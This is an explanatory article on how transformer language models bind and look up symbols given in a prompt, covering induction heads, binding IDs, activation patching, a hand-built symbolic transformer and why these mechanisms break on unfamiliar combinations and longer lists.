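# How Transformers Manipulate Symbols Given in a Prompt, and Why This Breaks on New Combinations

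## Symbols, circuits and what would count as a valid mechanism

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models in use today. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Much of that prediction uses regularities learned in training, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But a prompt can also give a token a meaning that holds only in that prompt. The letter "a" may stand for 5 in a few lines of program text and for 2 in the next prompt, so the model has to get the value from the prompt and use it. Large models often do this correctly, but they also fail in ways that a ten-line computer program would not, especially when a prompt combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network's internal computations produce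 its behaviour, have tried to find out what happens inside the model when it succeeds and when it fails.

### Symbols, binding and dereferencing

Here, a symbol is a token whose meaning comes from the prompt and not from the model's training. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) use a small example in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* to explain why researchers like to test with made-up symbols. Suppose a prompt shows "twice x" turning into "x x" and then gives "twice a". A model that continues with "a a" may have applied the pattern, or it may have drawn on the English meaning of "twice". If the prompt shows "thrice x" turning into "x x", the right continuation for "thrice a" is "a a", even though "thrice" means three times in English. If "GBq3" replaces "twice", the model has no English meaning to draw on.

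Binding is the link a model keeps between two items in the prompt, such as a variable and its value. An ordinary computer does this with its memory. The variable's name leads to the address where the value is stored, and the computer reads that address the same way whatever the value is. Transformers have no such memory built in (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025, *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*), so they must learn any binding they do. Dereferencing means using a variable to fetch what it stands for. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compare it to following a pointer to a place in memory and reading the data there.

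Finding c in the program "a=5, b=2, c=a" takes two lookups. The first returns "a", which is another variable, and the second returns 5. Wu and colleagues call the number of assignments along such a chain its referential depth, which is two in this case. The assignment "b=2" is a distractor because it doesn't affect the answer.

### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and sends it up through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one adds something to it:

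vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; every component reads from it and writes back into it by addition. Because the vector is wide, components can write in different directions without disturbing one another, and whatever one of them writes stays there unless a later one cancels it. The vector at the position of a token C can therefore hold both the identity of C and the fact that the token before it was B.

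The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Only attention heads move information from one position to another. A head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for each position, and then computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a single query. The product QKᵀ gives a score for each pair of positions, high where the query at one fits the key at the other. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. With d = 64, for example, raw scores of 32, 8 and 0 become 4, 1 and 0 after division by √d = 8, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The head averages the values with these weights, and one more learned matrix writes the result into the residual stream at the position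 of the query. In the language models at issue, a position can draw only on itself and on positions to its left.

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head's computation has two separate parts. The queries and keys alone determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices alone determine what it copies from there. A head can therefore find a position by one property and copy another. A variable lookup needs this because it has to match on the variable's name and return its value. The matching doesn't have to change when the value changes from 5 to 2.

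### The induction head

The induction head is the best understood circuit of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the string A B C A B, where a model should predict C next because C followed B last time. The circuit requires two attention heads in different layers.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies information about that token. The position of C therefore stores the fact that the preceding token was B. In the later layer, the induction head works at the last position, where the current token is the second B. Its query encodes the identity of B and matches the key at C, which also encodes B because of the earlier head. The induction head attends to C, copies the identity of C into the residual stream at the last position, and so raises the model's score for C as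 the next token.

One layer cannot do this because the vector at C holds nothing about B until the first head has acted, so the query has nothing to match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) makes this point in a model with one head per layer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit into five computations. The earlier head must attend to the previous token and copy it. The later head must read its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream, match the query to the key, and copy the result out. In the reading step, which is easy to overlook, the later head has to take its key from what the earlier head wrote at C and its value from C itself, although both are in the same vector.

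Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When a token A recurs, the head attends to the token B that followed it last time and makes B more likely as the next prediction. They emphasise that this rule holds whatever A and B are. The head does not store a table of which tokens follow which, so it can complete a pattern made of tokens that never appeared side by side in training. They also argue that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it has more of the text to go on. Their evidence is causal and strong for small attention-only models, but they rate it as medium and mainly correlational for large models.

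### What patching and ablation can show

A circuit, such as the induction circuit, is the subset of a model's components and their connections that carries out a given behaviour. To argue that a circuit works as described, researchers interfere with it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the behaviour collapses, the component mattered to it. A good ablation includes a control, since the collapse could otherwise be due to general damage to the model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all induction heads while models predicted made-up token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made little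 or no difference.

Patching is more selective. The researcher saves an internal activation from a run on one input and substitutes it for the corresponding activation in a run on another. Wu and colleagues change only the number at the root of a chain, for example turning "b=8, q=b, z=q" into "b=3, q=b, z=q". They then copy activations from the run with 3 into the run with 8, one place at a time. If a copy makes the model answer 3, the activation at that place carries the value that leads to the answer. Because the two programs are otherwise identical, the test distinguishes activations that carry the value from those that only encode that the input is a program.

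*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the copy affects what a patching experiment shows. Copying activations from a run that yields the right answer into one that does not shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction shows which are necessary for it. If two heads must both work to produce the answer, restoring only one does nothing, while breaking either one ruins the answer. If either head is enough on its own, breaking one does nothing. Real models do contain backup heads that may take over after an ablation, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation made up about 70% of the lost effect. An ablation that changes little is therefore weak evidence that the component played no part in the behaviour.

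*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of corruption method and metric can lead to different interpretations. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, so a second mechanism could handle the rest. Researchers also usually patch one component at a time and then use the measured effects to describe the whole circuit. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that a component's effect may differ when another component changes too. They tested this directly in one circuit, which picks the right name to end a sentence in the small model GPT-2. Changing an earlier head shifted a later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so the assumption that effects stay the same held there. It still needs a test each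 time, and an unfamiliar combination of inputs may well change several components at once.

For new combinations, the most important limit of patching is that it tests a model on a particular set of prompts and, as Heimersheim and Nanda state, supports no claim about the model's behaviour outside that set.

### Programmatically valid mechanisms

A mechanism is programmatically valid if it matches a program that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind, including inputs unlike those in training. A shortcut is a procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution without computing the intended rule.

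In the earlier program "a=5, b=2, c=a" with the query c, following the pointers gives 5. The shortcut "answer with the first value in the program" also gives 5. If the lines are reordered to "b=2, a=5, c=a", following the pointers still gives 5, but the shortcut gives 2. The shortcut will score well if most training programs happen to place the answer early. Wu and colleagues found a model relying on something close to this shortcut partway through training.

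Careless patching would not expose the shortcut either. Changing the 5 to a 7 in the original program makes both procedures return 7, so tracing the value from the first line to the output does not show which procedure the model uses. In the reordered program, the same change moves the pointer-following answer to 7 and leaves the shortcut's answer at 2. Even this test does not rule out other shortcuts. "Answer with whatever number a has" is right on both programs and fails only on something like "a=5, b=2, c=b". A handful of test prompts can rule out only the procedures that answer at least one of them differently from pointer-following, so researchers want to see how the model selects the value as well as whether the value reaches the output.

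The definition includes the words "of a stated kind" because a mechanism can be valid for some inputs and fail on others. Wu and colleagues built programs with chains of at most four assignments. A mechanism that handles every such chain is valid for chains up to four, even if it fails at five, and a network with a fixed number of layers may well have some such limit. Similarly, the induction rule is a valid program for strings in which each token has had only one successor. If B was followed once by C and once by D, "predict what followed last time" needs another clause to specify which to predict. A trained head also only approximates the rule, because the softmax never puts a weight of exactly 1 on the right position.

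### New combinations of familiar parts

A compositional distribution shift is a test whose inputs use familiar parts but combine them in ways, lengths, depths or rule forms that were absent or rare in training. The main kinds call for different things from a mechanism:

| Kind of shift | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| New symbols in an old structure | "twice x" becomes "x x", for many x | "twice wug", with "wug" new to this structure |
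| New pairings of parts | "look twice", and "run" only by itself | "run twice" |
| Longer inputs | programs of up to 10 lines | programs of 30 lines |
| Deeper nesting | a clause inside a sentence | a clause inside a clause inside a sentence |
| New rule forms | rules that repeat a word 2 to 8 times | a rule that repeats it 9 times |

The "run twice" case comes from SCAN, a 2018 dataset by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni with 20,910 commands built from 13 words. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) tests the rule that repeats nine times on networks trained with meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), a later method by Lake and Baroni.

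It is hard to build a test that contains the intended shift between training and test data. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, use a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner handles new sentences only if every word appears in a grammatical position it occupied in training. A quasi-systematic learner can do the same with embedded clauses, and a strongly systematic one can also handle words in positions they never occupied in training. Vegner and colleagues suspect that SCAN's random split requires only weak systematicity, because even with 98% of the training set withheld, each test command without a conjunction appears about eight times in the training data. They also conjecture that a sentence longer than any in training must put at least one word in a new position. If so, a test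 of length is partly a test of handling words in new positions.

Failure is also ambiguous, because a model may represent the parts and their roles correctly and still give the wrong answer if a later component mishandles that representation. Vegner and colleagues conclude that distinguishing this case from a model with no such representation requires examining the model's internals, not just its scores.

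Much of this testing goes back to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument against neural networks as theories of the mind. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A symbolic system explains this by default, since it builds both thoughts from the same relation and the same two terms, whereas a network may be able to represent one but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a symbolic system, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) notes. They were asking what guarantees systematic behaviour, not whether a network can show it. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language of just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table that lists all four behaves perfectly, but it doesn't explain why every speaker has all four and never three. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that even a symbolic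 system is systematic only by default, because a grammar can bar b from the first position, though this takes an extra rule.

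## A transformer built by hand to run a symbolic program

Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a neural network could implement a symbolic system, and Smolensky and colleagues built one that does. They wrote a symbolic program and translated it, step by step, into the weights of a modified transformer, with no training. Because they chose every weight, they know what each one contributes. This is rare, since researchers usually have to infer a network's mechanism from experiments.

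### Filling in a template

In the task, the prompt gives one question with its answer, then a new question. The first pair sets a template, and the model must put the new material into it. The main example, Swap, uses the prompt "Q B C V D E A D E V B C Q ...", where Q and A mark the start of a question and an answer. In the first pair, "B C" and "D E" change places around V, so the right continuation for the new question is "J K L V F G". The template is "Q x V y A y V x", where x and y are slots that hold strings of varying length and V is a delimiter, a fixed symbol that separates them. The same format covers turning "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)".

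An induction head gets this wrong at the first step. The last token is A, and D followed the earlier A, so the head would predict D instead of J. To produce J, a mechanism has to determine that the answer begins with the question's second slot, then find the symbol now in that slot.

A single example is sufficient under some restrictions. Delimiters must separate the slots, and no symbol may occur twice within one question or one answer. The slots of the new question must also hold different symbols from those in the example. The answer may leave out a slot or add fixed symbols of its own.

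### Condition-action rules

The program is written in what Smolensky and colleagues call Production System Language (PSL). A production is a rule with a condition and an action. If certain variables have certain values, the rule sets other variables. Symbolic AI has used such rules for decades, and several theories of human cognition are based on them.

In PSL, every token position has its own set of variables. The prompt supplies the position number and the symbol. The program then works out the region (which of the four parts of the prompt the token is in), the field (its role in the template) and the index, which is 0 for the first symbol of a field and 1 for any later one. For the Swap prompt, the result is:

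| Positions | Symbols | Region | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q | example question | FQ |
| 2–3 | B C | example question | F1 |
| 4 | V | example question | FV |
| 5–6 | D E | example question | F2 |
| 7 | A | example answer | FA |
| 8–9 | D E | example answer | F2 |
| 10 | V | example answer | FV |
| 11–12 | B C | example answer | F1 |
| 13 | Q | new question | FQ |
| 14–15 | F G | new question | F1 |
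| 16 | V | new question | FV |
| 17–19 | J K L | new question | F2 |
| 20 | A | new answer | FA |

Simple rules fill in the fields. V occurs in both questions, so it is a delimiter. The D in the example answer matches the D in the example question, so both get the field F2. In the new question, F comes right after Q, as B does in the example, so F gets B's field. J gets D's field because both follow V. Another rule extends each field to the right until the next delimiter.

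The program writes the answer by either continuing the current field or starting the next one. To continue, it finds the current symbol in the new question and copies the next symbol, as an induction head does, provided the next symbol belongs to the same field. To start a new field, it first looks up which field comes next in the example answer, then looks up where that field begins in the new question and copies the symbol there.

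| Current symbol | Next field, and where the example answer shows it | Position copied | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | F2, at position 8 | 17 | J |
| J | still F2 | 18 | K |
| K | still F2 | 19 | L |
| L | FV, at position 10 | 16 | V |
| V | F1, at position 11 | 14 | F |
| F | still F1 | 15 | G |

The lookup in the example answer compares only fields, never symbols, so it works the same way whatever the slots contain.

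The program is valid for templates that obey the restrictions on the prompt, but it can fail on others. If the second slot of the new question held "J K J L", then after the second J the program would return to the first J and copy K, repeating "J K" without ever reaching L. If the new question reused B, the program would treat B as a delimiter. Smolensky and colleagues call the ban on repeated symbols a provisional assumption.

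### From rules to weights

In the transformer, queries and keys test a rule's condition, and values carry out its action. For example, in the rule that fetches J, the query at position 20 specifies region = new question, field = F2 and index = 0. The key at each position contains that position's region, field and index, and only position 17 matches on all three. The value there contains the symbol J and the field F2, which replace the old entries at position 20. The final state of position 20 then becomes the starting state of position 21, with only the position number changed.

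Up to this point everything is still symbolic. A second translation turns it into numbers by giving each variable a register, a block of neurons with one neuron for every possible value. The neuron for the current value is 1 and the others are 0. Multiplying a query q by a key k therefore counts the variables on which they agree, and

q · k / ‖q‖²

is exactly 1 when they agree on everything the query asks for. With two matches out of three it is 2/3. An ordinary softmax would give such a near miss some weight, but this network ignores everything below 1 and reads from the leftmost perfect match. If there is none, the position keeps its old state.

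To replace A with J in a register, the network adds twice the new value to the old one, which puts 1 on the neuron for A and 2 on the neuron for J. It then keeps only the largest entry and sets it to 1. The network copies a value from one register to another using weights that contain an identity matrix, which passes on any value unchanged, so the weights treat J and K the same way.

Smolensky and colleagues call the result a Discrete-Attention-only Transformer, or DAT. It has about 30 layers, one per rule, each with one attention head and no MLP.

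A trained network is unlikely to have such tidy registers, but the method does not need them. Smolensky and colleagues show in an appendix that a state can also be a sum

T = Σ rᵢ ⊗ fᵢ

where rᵢ is a vector for variable i, fᵢ is a vector for its value, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. If the variable vectors are perpendicular and all vectors have length 1, then multiplying T by rᵢ gives back fᵢ exactly. The product of two states still equals the number of variables only when every value matches. Each neuron may now take part in storing every variable. A trained model could therefore run much the same program without any single neuron revealing it.

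### RASP, a related language

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had already proposed a way to write transformer computations as programs in 2021. Their language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), works on whole sequences, with one entry for each token. Operations on single entries correspond to MLPs. An attention head becomes a pair of operations: "select" marks which positions each position should read from, and "aggregate" averages the values there. This program reverses a string:

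```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "abcde", the indices are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and opp_index is 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The first position therefore reads from the last, the second reads from the second-to-last, and so on, which gives the output "edcba". Computing the length takes an attention head, which averages a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere to get 1/5, and an MLP, which turns 1/5 into 5. The program fits into two layers.

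A variable in RASP is an intermediate result of the program, such as opp_index, whereas a variable in PSL is a lasting property of a token, such as belonging to field F2. PSL rules can also test several properties at once, as the lookup of J does. RASP allows such combinations in principle, but Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2023 to turn RASP programs into weights, cannot handle them. PSL can repeat layers and pass a token's full state to the next position, which RASP cannot express. However, PSL programs need a transformer unlike those in use, while Tracr produces a fairly standard one.

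### What the construction assumes

The DAT differs from an ordinary language model in several ways besides its all-or-nothing attention. Some groups of layers repeat until nothing changes. An ordinary model starts each new position from the chosen token alone, while the DAT also carries over the region, the field and everything else it has computed. One parsing rule works from right to left, since the V at position 4 counts as a delimiter only because of the V at position 16. Smolensky and colleagues therefore say they come close to explaining how such in-context learning is possible in "a modestly modified type of transformer", rather than in an ordinary one.

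They also prove that PSL is Turing complete, meaning that PSL programs can compute any function a computer can. The proof uses PSL to simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one square at a time. Each token position serves as a square and stores a symbol, the machine's current state and a mark that shows whether the head is there. For each instruction of the machine, five rules write the new symbol, move the mark left or right, clear the old mark and spread the new state to all positions. The rules repeat until none applies. This requires layers that can repeat without limit and attention in both directions, so the proof does not apply to a single pass through an ordinary language model, which has a fixed number of layers and cannot attend to later tokens.

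The template task is narrower than this theorem might suggest. Smolensky and colleagues list 13 properties of symbolic computation, and Swap involves all but two, recursion and the combination of several templates. Both matter a great deal for new combinations of familiar parts. They are working on an extension that evaluates nested functions, such as "swap (twice (a b), swap (c, d))", which should give "d c a b a b", but they describe the results as preliminary.

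### Representable, learned and used

A transformer can represent a program if some setting of its weights would run it. It is a separate question whether training finds such a setting, and another whether a given pretrained model uses the program when it fills in a template. The construction proves only that the DAT can represent the program. Smolensky and colleagues say their work addresses "computability, and not learnability".

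Their own training runs suggest that learning the program is much harder than representing it. They trained several small networks on about 280,000 template prompts with one, two or four slots, each holding one, two or four symbols. The network most like the DAT was a six-layer transformer without MLPs. Its accuracy and the DAT's were:

| Test prompts | Trained transformer | DAT |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 99.9% | 100% |
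| Symbols that never filled a template in training | 0.7% | 100% |
| Seven symbols in every slot | 71% | 100% |
| Seven slots | 33% | 100% |

The trained network completes familiar prompts almost perfectly but is almost useless with unfamiliar symbols, even though the template is no harder to fill. During training, these symbols appeared only in prompts that asked the network to repeat a single symbol. The network may have learned a good lookup but had poor vectors for the new symbols, and accuracy alone cannot rule this out. These were exploratory runs with one network size and one training set-up, so they do not show that training can never produce the program. Friedman and colleagues got somewhat further in 2023 by training transformers so constrained that they could be converted into Python code. This worked on simple tasks but did not work well on long inputs.

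Smolensky and colleagues also gave the task to pretrained models in September and October 2024, using 100 prompts per model with one example in each prompt. GPT-4 scored 75%, Llama 3.1 405B 60%, GPT-4o 57%, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48% each, and Llama 3.1 8B 5%. These models are now old, and their scores don't show what current models can do.

Further tests on GPT-4 give some idea of where it went wrong. It scored 97% with two slots of one symbol each, but 62% with three slots of mixed lengths, 35% with five and 23% with ten. Long slots caused few errors, and it still scored 89% with ten symbols in every slot. Slots of uneven length may have been harder. With the same numbers of slots in both tests, it scored 100% when every slot had three symbols and 75% when the lengths varied. Increasing the number of examples to four raised the score from 75% to 96%, but ten examples gave 92%.

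A model that ran the DAT's program exactly would not get worse as slots are added. The drop in scores fits a model that runs a noisy version of the program, because every extra slot adds lookups that can fail, but it also fits a model that relies on some unrelated shortcut.

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out which program it uses, and Smolensky and colleagues use their construction to predict what they should find. If a trained model works like the DAT, some attention head should read from the positions that one of the rules selects, and some part of the residual stream should be the same for all the symbols in a slot, such as J, K and L, but differ between slots. They suggest testing such predictions with a method that Soulos and colleagues used in 2020 on an older type of network, a recurrent one trained on SCAN. Soulos and colleagues took the network's internal vector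 for "jump twice after run left", subtracted the part they attributed to "twice" and added the corresponding part for "thrice". The network then produced the right output for "jump thrice after run left". No one had tested the DAT's rules this way when Smolensky and colleagues wrote, although Yang and colleagues have since found heads in pretrained models that handle abstract symbols in a different task.

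## How models bind entities and look them up

The hand-built transformer of Smolensky and colleagues finds a symbol through a label, the field stored at its position. Ordinary language models aren't built with such labels, but they develop something similar in training. Researchers have studied it mainly with lists of simple facts, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", followed by a question about one of the facts. They call Ann, ale, Joe and jam entities. To answer the question, the model has to bind Ann to ale and Joe to jam.

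### Binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) tests models with a prompt that says Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks for Bob's city. Models learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt connects Bob with Thailand. The paper proposes that the model gives each pair an abstract label, called a binding ID. Alice and France share ID 0, and Bob and Thailand share ID 1. To answer the question, the model looks up the country with the same ID as Bob.

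On this account, the vector at a country's token is a sum:

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country a and b(k) represents the ID k. Names work the same way, with ID vectors of their own.

If the model adds the ID, a researcher can change it by arithmetic. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the vector at the first country from the vector at the second in each of 500 sample prompts, then averaged the differences. Averaging cancels out the particular countries and leaves b(1) − b(0). Adding this difference at France and subtracting it at Thailand should swap their IDs, so that the model connects Alice with Bangkok. The table shows how often the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA still gave the original answer.

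| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets restored the answers because the original partners matched again. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing, so general disruption to the model does not explain the result.

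Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the model uses the tokens' positions to look up the answer. They shifted the position information of the two names until it was swapped, and the answers hardly changed. The lookup therefore depends on the label that the model has already written into the vector rather than on the token's position.

Labels from one task partly work in another. With three pairs per prompt, the model's accuracy was 88% when Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with others from the same task. It was 71% with labels from a prompt about coloured shapes and 47% with labels from short biographies, while guessing would give 33%. The labels also lie on a continuous scale. When two labels were close together, accuracy with two pairs fell to about 50%, which is chance. A longer list needs more labels that stay far enough apart, but these experiments used only two or three pairs.

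Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tried from two model families, although they found a different mechanism in one question-answering task. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a similar exchange of IDs.

### Order labels and lookbacks

The exchange experiments show that the labels exist, but not what information they contain. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) provides partial evidence about this from a task with seven boxes. The prompt states that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on, and ends with "Box F contains the". In LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, the paper identifies 72 attention heads that together reached the full model's accuracy of 66%, compared with 14% for guessing.

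The heads work in sequence. The first group gathers information about the box named in the question, the second finds the position of its object in the list, and the third passes this position to the end of the prompt. The last group uses the position to attend to the object and copy it.

Prakash and colleagues tested what the middle of the chain passes on by using two prompts with different boxes and objects. The first lists a book, a cup and a computer, with a question about the third box. The second lists a document, a pot and a cross, with a question about the first box. If a head carries the object's identity, copying its output from the first prompt into the second should make the model more likely to answer "computer". If it carries a position, the model should be more likely to answer "cross", the third object in the second prompt. About 70% of the heads in the two middle groups carried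 the position.

Models with extra training on arithmetic scored 82% on the box task. The same 72 heads alone recovered at least 88% of the models' performance and did the same jobs as before. These comparisons kept the type of prompt fixed, so they don't show whether one binding circuit also serves other types.

If the ID records order, a circuit that passes on positions is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the tokens' places hardly matter. While reading the list, the model would label Thailand's vector as belonging to the second pair, and it could then use that label without checking where the token stands. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) supports this reading. It found a small set of directions in the vectors that mainly encodes order, and changing the vectors along these directions changed which entities the model bound together.

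Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced such order labels through Llama 3 70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. It answers using an operation the paper calls a lookback, which copies one label to two places. The copy beside information the model may need later is the address, and the copy at the token where the model will use that information is the pointer. When the pointer in the query matches the address in the key, attention dereferences the pointer by retrieving the stored information, called the payload, from the value.

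The model uses two lookbacks in a row:

| Layers | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | Stores order labels at the characters and the containers |
| 33–38 | Stores these labels at the drink, together with the drink's own order label |
| Around 34 | Matches the character and container in the question, and brings the drink's order label to the last token |
| 34–52 | Holds the drink's order label at the last token |
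| 52–56 | Uses this label to find the drink and copy its name |

Patching separates the order label from the name of the drink. In one story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, which is the right answer. In the other, the characters come in the opposite order and the drinks are new, so the right answer is tea, the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", since the vector already contained the name. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is the drink that the label "first" refers to in the coffee story.

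A lookback resembles an induction head, but it can match two tokens by a label they share rather than by the tokens themselves. The model has copied the label, such as "first", to both tokens, so they can match even if they have nothing else in common.

The stories had only two characters and two containers, so every item was either first or last in its list. This test therefore could not show whether the labels still work in the middle of a longer list.

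### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested models on lists of up to 20 facts, calling each fact an entity group. They found that models retrieve an answer using three mechanisms at once. The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list, such as "second". The lexical mechanism uses the entity named in the question, such as Ann, to find the entity paired with it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer entity itself.

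On an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of prompts that make them disagree:

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
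| Right answer | tea | pie |

They patched the vector at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer, from the counterfactual run into the original one. The new answer then shows what the vector contained:

| Information in the copied vector | How the model uses it in the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Group 2" (positional) | Reads the second group | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | Finds Ann's group | ale |
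| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | Finds pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Answers its own question | tea |

Some questions need the reflexive mechanism, even though it seems roundabout to look up pie with a pointer that already leads to pie. They need it because a token cannot attend to later tokens. For "Who loves tea?", a lexical lookup would have to find the word "tea" in the vector at Tim, which cannot contain it because tea comes later in the sentence. The model can instead copy a pointer to Tim forward to tea. When the question mentions tea again, the model picks up this pointer, carries it to the last token and follows it back to Tim.

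"Pie" is also the right answer to the counterfactual prompt, so the copied vector might have contained the answer itself. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the counterfactual answer with "cod", which appears nowhere in the original prompt. If the vector contained the answer, the model should output "cod". It did not, because the pointer referred to a word that wasn't in the prompt. When they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the model did output "cod", so it was able to give an answer absent from the prompt.

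Another experiment separates the reflexive mechanism from the lexical one. When the answer came first in its group, cutting attention from the entity in the question to its earlier mention reduced accuracy to 6%, because the model could no longer pick up the pointer. When the answer came later in its group, cutting the question entity's attention to every entity in the list still left accuracy at 90%, because a lexical lookup uses the entity's identity, which the question already provides.

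Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten tasks, ranging from objects in boxes to Python dictionaries. They tested two of the models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two of them. Rewording the facts made no real difference.

### The positional signal in longer lists

With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it explained only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Many other answers came from groups near the right position, as if the position were stored as "around the tenth" instead of "tenth".

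The lexical and reflexive mechanisms dominated in the middle, and which one contributed more depended on the answer's position within its group. Given a fact such as "Mary performed pop music on the guitar", models relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism for questions about the person, mainly on the lexical mechanism for questions about the instrument, and on both for questions about the type of music.

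The model's activations show why position is unreliable for the middle groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the group number from these activations. The classifiers could tell the first and last groups apart from the rest, but the middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists. To control for the extra text in longer lists, the researchers padded shorter ones with filler to the same length, and the results still depended mainly on the number of groups. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reached a similar result with an automatic method that separates the inputs a proposed mechanism explains well from the rest. In lists of ten, the positional mechanism explained the first three groups and the last one well, but not the six in between.

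A program that finds a group's number and then reads that group works for a list of any length. The model's version fails on longer lists because the model cannot keep enough group numbers distinct. Success with two or three groups was therefore good evidence that the model uses positional lookup in very short lists, but it did not show that this lookup would work in longer ones.

### A formula for the mixture

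Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the combined effect with a score for each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with its peak at i_P and width σ. A bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group. The weights w set the strength of each mechanism, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The two pointer weights depend on the group they point to, and the width depends on the position:

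σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. A bell curve that gets wider also gets lower, so the positional term loses height wherever it becomes vague.

In an example with made-up numbers, a list has five groups, with σ = 1, w_pos = 4, w_lex = 2 and w_ref = 1. After patching, the positional mechanism points to group 3, the lexical one to group 4 and the reflexive one to group 1.

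| Group | Positional term | Lexical term | Reflexive term | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 1 | 1.22 | 10.7% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 | 15.6% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 2 | 0 | 2.97 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 3.9% |

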